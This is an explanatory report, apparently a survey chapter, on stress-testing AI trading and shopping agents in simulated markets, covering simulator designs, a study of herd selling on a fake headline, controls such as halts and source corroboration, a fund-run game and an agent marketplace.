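Rule-based traders are fast, and testers can read the rules to find out why the price fell. But the traders can't read a headline, so someone has to translate "regulator investigates bank" into a number, such as a 10% cut in what the traders think the share is worth, and that number may determine the result of the test. The traders also panic only if the designer has given them a rule for it. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure such a market is realistic.

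Adding other traders doesn't guarantee that the tool's orders affect the price it gets. *StockMARL* (Zou and Siebers, 2025) places a learning agent among six types of rule-based trader, including one that follows the crowd. But the learning agent buys and sells at the day's opening price, so its price would not worsen as it filled a large order. Before relying on any simulator, testers should send it one small order and one very large one and compare the prices.

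### Simulators learned from market data

Designers can also train a model on records of how markets behave. Li and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia, trained MarS on past orders, much as developers train an LLM on text. One part predicts the next order from the preceding ones and the state of the order book. Another predicts the general mix of orders in the next minute. The largest versions have about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A simulated clearing house matches each generated order, together with any orders from the user's tool. The resulting book becomes the input for the next prediction, so the tool's trades influence what the simulated market does next.

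To test this, the researchers let a trading program buy shares in instalments. Across many runs, the price impact followed the square-root rule. This is encouraging because a simulator in which orders had no effect on prices, or far too large an effect, would have failed the test, although the rule provides little information about crises.

Li and colleagues also tried to steer MarS towards a chosen course of events, as a stress test requires. Steering it along a historical price path raised the correlation between the simulated and real paths from 0.23 to 0.47, but the correlation fell to 0.33 when a user's orders also entered the market. Some of this drop is desirable, because a market that follows its script whatever the tool does is little better than a replay. Testers who impose a 20% price fall therefore have to decide how closely the simulator must follow it. They could script only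 the first shock and let the market develop freely afterwards.

A learned simulator may also be least accurate in abnormal markets, which are the conditions stress testers most need it to reproduce. Li and colleagues ran MarS on a real case of market manipulation from China's securities regulator and compared simulated with actual spreads. On their measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, MarS scored 0.870 before the manipulation, 0.835 during it and 0.873 afterwards. They propose using such drops to detect manipulation. The drop also gives stress testers a small reason to trust the simulator less in such conditions.

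### The imitation-learning simulator

*An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, presented at the 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI research association, describes a smaller system. Zhang and Yu built it using minute-by-minute data from 2019 to 2024 on QQQ, a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100 share index. They divided the data into rising, falling and sideways periods and trained ten agents, each on a different period. The agents learned to imitate a model trader that had access to future prices and bought before large rises and sold before large falls. Another neural network learned to combine the ten agents' actions into the next price change. Zhang and Yu then trained a reinforcement-learning agent to trade in this market, where its orders were added to those of the other agents.

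They tested the trained agent on 12 periods of historical data that it hadn't seen, against three alternatives:

| Strategy | Average return | Average largest drawdown | Return in rising markets | Return in falling markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained in the simulator | 1.98% | 4.97% | 12.24% | −6.63% |
| Buying and holding the fund | 0.96% | 9.11% | 18.64% | −14.19% |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded data | 0.97% | 9.11% | 18.64% | −14.19% |
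| Imitation learning on recorded data | −0.64% | 2.98% | 0.91% | −1.25% |

A rough calculation suggests that holding less of the fund wouldn't fully explain the agent's results. An investor with 55% in the fund and the rest in cash would have had about the same drawdown, but an average return of only about 0.5%. However, the test covered only twelve periods, and Zhang and Yu give no margin of error.

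The results also don't show that the simulated market reacted correctly. Zhang and Yu criticise backtests for ignoring price impact, but their 12 tests are backtests. They don't report how far an order of a given size moves the simulated price. The system covers a single asset, and it can't represent a shortage of buyers because it has no order book. The ten background agents may not form a realistic market either. In a trial on unseen data, each ended within 0.01% of its starting wealth, and one never traded. Zhang and Yu plan to add an order book and then run several months of trading at live prices without real money. At present the system is better suited to training a trading agent than to stress-testing one.

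### Markets populated by LLMs

LLM traders can read the same headline as the tool and react to its meaning. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) was an early attempt to simulate a market with such traders. Its scenarios included an interest-rate cut, an inflation shock and the arrival of a large trader.

*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to act as an investor and gives it a portfolio and the balance of buy and sell orders. The model returns a price, a side (buy or sell), a volume and a reason. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep order volume above zero and avoid extremes. This probably keeps the market active, but real traders often withdraw or sell everything in a crisis, so a stress test with that instruction could make the market look calmer than it would be.

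The largest of these systems is *MarketSim*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. An LLM is far too slow to trade in fractions of a second, so *MarketSim* splits each simulated investment firm into two parts. An LLM plays the fund manager, who reads news, company reports and market data, remembers earlier results, and sets a target price and a mix of strategies. Fast rule-based traders carry out these instructions. Including market makers and small investors, the simulation has more than 15,000 participants. The simulated exchange matches their orders by price and time, using a clock that counts in nanoseconds.

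The researchers fed the simulation more than 12,000 real news articles, policy documents and earnings reports. They tested it on shares from eight sectors in three situations: a tariff shock, the market debut of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and company earnings announcements. The simulated prices differed from the real ones by 3.48% on average. *MarketSim* reports that this is better than the leading alternatives. Removing parts of the design made the results substantially worse.

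It's hard to tell how good 3.48% is without a simple comparison. One chart in the paper shows a share on a scale from $94 to $98 over several days in January 2025, and a constant guess of $96 would have been wrong by at most about 2%. The input news may also have revealed which way prices moved. One headline reports that the NASDAQ and the S&P 500 had tumbled, so an LLM could lower its target price without predicting anything. A made-up crisis has no such reports unless the testers write them.

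### Connecting the tool

The connection should resemble the one the tool will have in use. If the tool normally sends orders through a broker's software interface, testers can build a simulated interface that accepts the same messages and returns the same confirmations and errors. An LLM often gives its order as a short structured reply, such as one listing price, side, volume and reason, and a small program translates that reply into an exchange message. Testers have to check this program too, because a misplaced decimal point there would look like a reckless decision by the tool.

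The tool should receive only the information it would have in a real market. In Wheeler and Varner's simulator, every participant can look up prices, volumes and order book depth, but cash and holdings are private and orders are anonymous. News needs a time stamp and should reach the tool and the other traders with realistic delays. If the tool gets a headline ten minutes before everyone else, its good results are not evidence that it would do well in a real market.

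Position limits that the firm has built into the tool are part of the tool under test, while those set by the broker or exchange, such as a rule against selling shares one doesn't own, are part of the environment. Either may block a bad order, but testers should log the attempt as well as the refusal. If a tool tries to sell ten times its holdings, its owner would want to know, even if the order was rejected and no money was lost.

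### The same day with and without the tool

Suppose the tool sells during a simulated crisis and the price falls by 8%. To find out how much of the fall the tool caused, testers need to know what would have happened without it. They can run the same crisis in the simulator without the tool, which is impossible in a real market.

Simulators use random numbers to decide things like when each trader acts and how much it wants to buy. A generator produces these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Testers can run the same day twice with one seed, once with the tool and once without, and compare the results to see the tool's effect. Each trader needs its own generator for this. If they all share one, adding the tool changes which numbers the others receive, and the two days differ for reasons unrelated to the tool's trades.

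Using the same seed for the runs with and without the tool makes the estimate of its effect much more precise. Suppose the day's price change has a standard deviation of s = 1.5% across seeds. If the two runs use separate seeds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√2, or 2.1%. If they share a seed and their results have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.67% when ρ is 0.9. At that correlation, measuring the tool's average effect with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 45 pairs of runs with shared seeds, compared with 450 with separate seeds.

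Li and colleagues illustrate a trading program's effect more loosely, by comparing the simulated price with the program to the recorded price from the same day. But without steering or outside orders, MarS's simulated prices had a correlation of only 0.23 with the recorded path, so much of the gap in any single run may not come from the program. It would be better to compare two simulated runs, one with the program and one without.

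It is often useful to run a second comparison in which a simple program replaces the tool and sells the same quantity in equal instalments. If the price falls just as far, the problem is the size of the order, and a different AI model won't solve it. If the price falls less, the tool's timing made the drop worse.

Testers can use the same method to isolate the effect of a piece of information. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, ran five markets of ten LLM agents each. They kept the prompts identical except for one block, which announced a price level for the day without telling anyone to trade towards it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the announcements brought the market's price path closer to the announced path by 0.31 when the announced path was the historical one, and by 0.42 when it was the mirror image of the historical one.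 When the prompts also included news, the effects fell to 0.18 and 0.33. A single extra item in a prompt can move a whole simulated market, so testers who reword a scenario between runs may mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the tool.

Shared seeds work less well when LLMs play the other traders, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers can store and reuse the LLMs' answers, but only until the tool's first trade changes the prices in their prompts.

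### Speed, cost and detail

LLM markets therefore need more runs than rule-based ones, and each run costs more. *Shachi* (2025) describes a simulation of 50 LLM traders over 1,500 rounds, run with only three seeds. Three runs may be enough to illustrate how a market behaves, but they give almost no information about rare failures. If a tool did not fail in any of the three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

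*Bridging Semantics and Utilities* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares a new design for a simulated market with two earlier ones, StockAgent and TwinMarket. In the earlier designs, every trader sends its own prompt to the LLM. A run with 500 traders took 10,710 LLM calls, 37 to 38 million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) and a little over half an hour. In the new design, the LLM reads the news once a day for each of three types of investor, and a formula turns that reading into an order for each trader. This took 90 calls, half a million tokens and about two minutes. A stress test of 200 runs would need about 7.5 billion tokens and more than four days with the older designs, but roughly 100 million tokens and six hours with the new one.

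The formula also makes the traders easier to control. In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues reworded the descriptions of LLM traders without changing their meaning, and 44% of the new versions changed the trades by more than the usual random variation. With the formula, more cautious traders always placed smaller orders.

When thousands of simulated traders share one reading of the news, differing only by a little random noise, the design makes them likely to buy and sell together. This matters little when testing how one tool copes with a falling market, but it partly determines the result when testing whether many AI investors would sell at once. MarketSim has a milder form of this problem, since some of its small investors base their estimate of a share's value on the LLM fund managers' average target price.

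More behavioural detail doesn't always make a simulated market more accurate. Wang and colleagues simulated a group of large Chinese shares over the first quarter of 2025. The daily returns in their market had a correlation of 0.45 with the real ones, compared with −0.18 for a version that used only numerical indicators and no LLM. Reading the news seems to have helped. But both versions matched the real market's direction on only about half the days. Over the quarter, the real market fell by 2.6%, while the simulated market rose by 42% with the LLM and by 7.4% without it.

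For most firms, it makes sense to run thousands of scenarios in a fast rule-based market, then repeat the worst of them in fewer runs with LLM traders. The fast market will miss crises that start with how people interpret news, so some scenarios should go straight to the LLM traders.

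## What happens when many AI investors face the same shock?

A market can absorb a bad sale by one AI tool more easily than the same sale by several hundred copies of that tool. Testers have to simulate a population of tools to see the difference, but calling an LLM for every trader at every step would be expensive. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reduced this cost by putting the same trading decision to three LLMs under many conditions and recording how often each one bought, sold or held. They then filled a simulated market with up to 800 simple programs that bought, sold or held at the same rates.

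### How three LLMs react to a headline

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-flash and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash. Each prompt described a position of 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, along with recent prices. The price change over the last five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%, and the position was either new or already down 3%. Half of the prompts also contained a fake headline, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 resulting prompts three times.

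| Model | Sold after the headline | Without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 100% | Bought after falls in up to 67% of cases if the position was new, sold in up to 33% if it was losing money |

When these models sold on the unsourced headline, they sold all or nearly all of their 300 shares. An investor who doubted the report might instead sell 50 shares and wait for confirmation.

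An accounting investigation is alarming news, so the researchers also tried a cut in the company's profit forecast and the resignation of its chief executive. They also tried a different prompt, in which analysts summarise the situation and a risk manager urges caution. With every combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the new prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27.

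The models differed more when they received hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes, and all three models sold everything each time they read it. Two other hoaxes were a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account (with one name changed, because Gemini often recognised the original) and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases after reading these, while Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. Luna's caution evidently depends on the wording or apparent source of the news, since it sold after reading the press release and usually sold after reading the SEC headline.

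### A market with one share

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock, in steps of one second. The stock's true value stays at $100 a share. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. In calm conditions, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004. The simulation allows this price impact to rise fivefold when prices become volatile, because buyers grew scarce in the Flash Crash of 2010.

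Each AI agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, with the agents' turns staggered. The interval is based on Wang and Saxena's timing of TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several LLM agents discuss each trade. TradingAgents took more than 240 seconds per decision. If an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

The researchers tested three shocks, each starting ten minutes into the hour:

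| Shock | What happens | Fall without AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving the SEC report | 0.1% |
| Sell program | An outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | An outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, as a stand-in for the 2010 crash | 9.2% |

The simulation ran 50 times in each setting, using the same random numbers with and without the agents. A fall to at least 5% below the true value counted as a flash crash.

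### From rare to certain between 100 and 300 agents

When agents sold at DeepSeek's frequencies, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of DeepSeek's. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 9.6% on average before recovering.

Those 400 agents own 120,000 shares, exactly as many as the outside seller sells with a fall of only 2.6%. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why the agents do so much more damage. The outside seller sells 120,000 shares in 600 seconds, or 200 a second. Value traders buy 80 a second for each dollar that the price is below $100, so they can match the seller once the price has fallen by

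**200 / 80 = $2.50**

which is close to the simulated 2.6%. The same calculation for the outside crash gives $9.17, against a simulated fall of 9.2%. It also explains why halving the number of value traders doubled the sell program's effect to 5.1%, while halving or doubling the price impact left it at 2.6%.

The agents' orders all arrive within one 240-second decision cycle. If the 120,000 shares were sold evenly over that time, 500 would be sold each second and the price would fall by about $6. Bunched orders and fewer buyers plausibly account for the rest of the 9.6% fall. A single 300-share order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, and several can arrive before value traders have bought much.

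The results with 200 agents support this explanation. If these agents sold at an even pace, the price would fall by only about $3, too little for a flash crash, yet more than 90% of the runs crashed. When the researchers kept the price impact constant, no runs crashed. With 400 agents, every run crashed even at constant price impact, as we would expect if steady selling alone lowered the price by about $6.

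### Deepening a fall that someone else started

The sell program and the outside crash involve no false news, so the agents react only to prices. Luna's agents did nothing, and the market behaved as if they weren't there. DeepSeek's agents began selling once they were losing money. The sell program ended in a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 of them in the market, and in 94% with 300. Gemini's agents did some buying as prices fell, and it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs.

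DeepSeek's agents also made the outside crash worse. The average fall grew from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. In the runs with 400, the agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below the true value.

These figures rest on only nine answers for each combination of price change, position and headline. Wang and Saxena tested the effect of this by redrawing the answers at random 30 times. The fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in the middle 90% of redraws. But for 800 Gemini agents and the sell program, the crash rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Gemini rarely sold on price alone, so one or two extra "sell" answers can decide the result. A tester who wants to know whether a Gemini-based tool would amplify a small fall needs many more answers from it.

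The outside crash was worse when agents made decisions more often, reaching 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240. A firm that speeds up its trading tool to react sooner in a crisis could therefore worsen the crisis if many other firms do the same.

### Which controls worked

The researchers then added controls one at a time:

- An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The threshold is three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in calm trading. The halt works without an LLM call.
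- Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- Source corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- The exchange pause copies the American "limit up-limit down" rule for large stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the last five minutes and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds.

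The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| *No AI agents in the market* | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

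The automatic halt removed the agents' effect on the two price shocks and most of their effect after the headline. Hard limits worked less well against the headline because agents sell on the news before they have lost anything. Corroboration worked perfectly against the headline, partly because the fake headline never has a second source. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. Real hoaxes can also arrive through respectable channels. The Emulex release came through a press-release service, so a tool that checked only the source's name would probably have accepted it.

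The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price and the price doesn't stay at the edge of the band. In the outside crash, the pause started about twice per run and reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a position once its price falls to a set level, were far worse than no control. With a stop-loss at 3%, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first automatic sales pushed the price down to other agents' stop levels, and their sales triggered still more. A single investor may well want a stop-loss, but in a market of similar agents it is safer for a breached limit to stop the agent from trading, as the hard limits in the table do.

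The automatic halt can also trigger when it isn't needed. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini's more active agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether a halt would trap investors in a share that should fall. They cut the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the automatic halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

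All these results assume that every agent in the market has the control. They also depend on the value traders, who know the share is worth $100 and never run out of money. In a real panic, some of the buyers who are supposed to bring the price back may panic too.

### Assumptions that change the crash rate

The most important assumption is probably the shared 240-second cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, compared with 100% when they shared a cycle. With 600 agents, the rate was 97%. The outside crash was less sensitive to this change and still deepened from 9.2% to 13.3% with 400 agents.

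Selling in instalments helped in a similar way. With 200 agents, splitting each sale into two equal orders reduced the crash rate from about 90% to between 13% and 17%. With four orders, no runs crashed. With 400 or more agents, every run crashed either way. Both changes raise the number of agents needed for a crash because they spread the selling over time.

Different instructions also made the agents less alike. Wang and Saxena told each agent to act for one of five types of investor: a long-term saver, a value investor, a cautious retiree, a day trader or a momentum trader, who buys rising shares and sells falling ones. With these instructions, the headline caused a crash in 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but still caused one in every run with 400. Luna's agents had ignored prices until then, but the addition of momentum traders led 400 of them to turn the sell program into a flash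 crash in every run.

The programs in the market only imitate the LLMs, and an LLM might behave differently when it sees prices that its own copies have moved. The researchers checked this by having Luna make the agents' decisions for the ten minutes after the headline, which took more than 10,000 calls. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the imitation. This justifies using the imitation for Luna, at least for the headline. The check doesn't cover DeepSeek, whose reaction to falling prices matters more.

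The agent counts apply to a thinly traded share, in which selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run. Wang and Saxena compare that number with the more than 150,000 AI-run trading accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported by September 2026. About 1% of those accounts would be enough to cause such a crash, but only if they all held the same share and used the same model's decisions. Nobody outside the broker is likely to know how close the accounts come to meeting those conditions.

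### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents with their FARSIGHT framework to find out whether trading tools already have such controls. None of the papers describes a halt that works without waiting for an LLM, and none describes a design that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source to confirm it. Fourteen of the designs read news, and 12 use models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so a single false story or model flaw could affect most of them at once.

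Seven of the 15 teams had released their code, but none of these releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the LLM. QuantAgent's release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss described in its paper, so someone who chose it based on the paper would get a tool without its main protection.

AI tools in real markets do have some limits. None of the seven releases can place an order, and a firm that connected one to a broker could add its own controls. American brokers must also block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. But those limits protect the broker from a customer who trades too much, and 400 customers who each sold 300 shares might not breach any of them.

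### A run on a fund

The agents in this market never consider what the other agents will do. In a run on a bank or an investment fund, what others will do often matters most, because those who withdraw late may bear the costs of earlier withdrawals. Anand, an economist at Germany's central bank, and three co-authors tested AI investors in such a situation. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, published their working paper in May 2026.

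In the game that Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, use, 50 investors each own one share of a fund. Thirty of them can redeem their share now and receive 1, while the other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, because it can't find buyers at full price on short notice. What the remaining assets earn depends on the strength of the economy, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. If W investors redeem, everyone who stays receives

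**2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)**

Suppose θ is 0.6. An investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors redeem. The best decision therefore depends on what the others do. If everyone expects the others to stay, everyone stays, and if everyone expects a run, everyone redeems. Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, because no investor could do better by changing only their own decision.

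Both equilibria exist when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range, investors should redeem whatever the others do, and above it, they should stay. Investors as a group are better off staying whenever θ is above 0.5, so any redemptions above that level are a needless run.

### Why Q-learning investors run from a healthy fund

The researchers first gave the 30 decisions to programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. After trying an action, it moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It often acts at random early on, and less often as practice continues. Each program practised for 500,000 rounds.

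When the fund's return was certain for a given θ, the programs coordinated well. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was above. An investor should switch at that same point if each of the others is equally likely to stay or leave.

The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund succeeds and pays the full return. If it fails, those who stay get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. The programs instead redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average even if everyone else leaves.

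A rough calculation with the paper's learning rate shows how this can happen. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody is redeeming, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. A program that has learned this value multiplies its estimate by 0.9 after each default. Five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but practice lasts long enough for such runs to occur. The program then redeems, so it stops seeing the rounds in which staying would have paid off. By the end of practice it tries a random action less than 1% of the time, so it rarely corrects its estimate. Each redemption also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which makes others more likely to redeem.

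Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. To check the explanation, Anand and colleagues reduced the loss in a default while keeping the average payoff the same. When investors got back 0.75 instead of nothing, the level of θ at which they switched fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 0.77. Slower learning also delayed the run, but only because bad luck took longer to lower the estimates.

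This is a useful warning for anyone who trains a trading tool by trial and error, since average returns alone wouldn't reveal the problem. It is less clear how far the warning applies to real tools. The researchers chose Q-learning partly because it is easy to understand, and a program that kept experimenting would correct its estimates. They consider endless experimentation unrealistic, though, because it costs investors money.

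### Why identical LLM investors disagree

The researchers also ran the game with DeepSeek's R1 model, making a separate call for each of the 30 investors. Every call used the same prompt, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Like the Q-learning programs, the investors all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high. But in the middle range, where both equilibria exist, some redeemed and others stayed. The risk of default made almost no difference, because the LLM worked out average payoffs instead of learning from bad experiences.

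The investors disagreed because they made different assumptions about each other, not because of poor arithmetic. In the runs with default risk, the LLM's written reasoning correctly put the break-even number of redemptions at 20 when θ = 0.6. But the prompt gave no information about what the others would do, so each investor had to guess. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they expected caution, treated both actions as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. Even with randomness set to zero, tiny numerical differences between calls apparently led to different reasoning.

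The account of these guesses comes from a second LLM that read and sorted the reasoning. What an LLM writes before it answers may not fully reveal why it gave that answer, so the number of redemptions is stronger evidence than the explanation. When the researchers removed every reference to funds and investors from the prompt and described only two actions with payoffs, fewer of the LLM investors chose the action equivalent to redeeming.

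This disagreement has mixed effects for the fund. At θ = 0.6, a partial run by ten investors leaves those who stay with 1.13 each, so they still come out ahead. But a manager can't easily predict whether ten or 25 will leave, and staying stops being worthwhile once 20 leave.

### What private signals change

In another experiment, the investors no longer knew θ. Each received a private signal equal to θ plus a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction (or 0.01 in a more precise version). The standard theory predicts that investors will settle on a single cutoff and redeem if their signal is below it. With the paper's settings, the predicted cutoff is about 0.57.

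The LLM investors followed this prediction closely. In one round with θ at 0.55, all 30 reasoned that the others would use a cutoff. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed. Private information made their behaviour more predictable, but it didn't prevent needless runs, because investors with signals between 0.5 and 0.57 still left a fund that was worth staying in.

LLM investors might not coordinate as well in practice. The prompt described exactly how the signals were generated, and some of the LLMs recognised the problem from economic theory. Real investors rarely know how accurate other people's information is. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement when the prompt leaves out this description.

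For the Q-learning investors, less precise signals led to more redemptions. Some received a bad signal and left, so those who stayed earned lower rewards and learned to leave more often. The working paper's detailed results show that these investors clearly responded to private signals when there was no default risk. With default risk and precise signals, they redeemed at almost every θ. However, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe them as unresponsive to private signals in their short summary in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*.

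### Why the findings on herding differ

Some experiments suggest that LLMs herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with LLMs in place of people. Each participant in these studies has private information and can see how others have traded. The LLMs relied mostly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people. Instructing them to maximise profit could still induce them to follow the crowd when that was the profitable choice.

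This is compatible with Wang and Saxena's results because the studies measure different things. In the laboratory studies, an investor herds by setting aside its own information to copy others, while the agents in Wang and Saxena's market sell together because they have all read the same headline. A model can avoid the first kind of herding and still be prone to the second. Luna, for example, never traded on price changes alone, so it didn't follow other sellers, but 300 Luna agents crashed the market in every headline run.

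Wang and Saxena also cite other studies of shared information or instructions. Ross and colleagues found that LLM traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced a share together, and that more capable models behaved more alike. Apte found that shared prompts concentrated the actions of LLM traders in a stress test of market trading. In the redemption game, identical prompts had the opposite effect in the middle range, probably because the prompt supported two reasonable answers, whereas a headline about an accounting investigation gives a much stronger reason to sell. Whether identical tools act alike depends on the problem as well as the model, so testers should include some scenarios with an obvious response and some without.

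The effect of a shock also depends on the other traders in the market. Anand and colleagues describe Lopez-Lira's simulated market, which puts LLM traders alongside value investors, momentum traders, market makers and contrarians, who trade against the prevailing trend. The contrarians are likely to buy during a wave of selling. The designer decides how many of them to include, so a calm result in the simulation may be a poor guide to a real market in which most AI investors have similar instructions.

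Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. When Wang and Saxena split their agents equally among the three LLMs, the headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents. But with 400 agents, the mixture limited the outside crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because a third of the agents now ignored prices.

They also cite a study of a prediction market in which ten LLM forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A common formula for this equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a correlation of about 0.7, at which even a hundred forecasters would be worth only about 1.5. If trading tools were as closely correlated, adding more of them would increase selling in a crisis without adding much variety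 of opinion.

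## What do sandboxed marketplaces reveal about AI buyers, sellers and price-setters?

A tool that shops, bargains or sets prices can cause harm without causing a crash. A customer may overpay, a dishonest seller may trick the customer's AI agent, or competing sellers may all keep their prices high. The market can look calm while this happens, so testers need a benchmark, such as the best purchase the customer could have made or the price that competition would produce.

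### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Microsoft researchers built an open-source marketplace in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. In the experiments that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Magentic Marketplace*, the customers want Mexican food or a contractor. All the customers and businesses are invented. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, for example a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase goes like this:

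1. The customer's agent searches the marketplace and gets back names and short descriptions of businesses.
2. It sends messages to some of them to ask about items, prices and extras, and the businesses' agents reply.
3. A business's agent sends an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The researchers score each purchase as

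**utility = value × fit − price**

Each purchase is scored by multiplying its value by its fit and subtracting the price paid. The value is twice the average price of the items. The fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22. Buying them for $10 at a restaurant with live music and the other extra the customer requested scores $12, while buying them for $9 at one without live music scores −$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. This method undervalues near misses, since most people would get some benefit from a meal without live music.

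With a realistic search function, the leading commercial models did better than choosing randomly among businesses that sold the right items, or choosing the cheapest of these without checking the extras. When the marketplace gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash nearly reached the highest possible welfare, so much of the welfare loss came from failing to find the right business. Some smaller models had more basic problems. Qwen3-14b, for example, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without comparing them.

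### First offers, long lists and false claims

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't generally lead to better purchases.

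Bansal and colleagues suspect that badly matched businesses often reply early and that agents accept early offers. The agents chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 looked for contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could then gain more by replying faster than by cutting its price. But if the offers are equally good, taking the first costs the customer nothing. Testers should also run the market with the best offer arriving last and measure how much money the agent loses.

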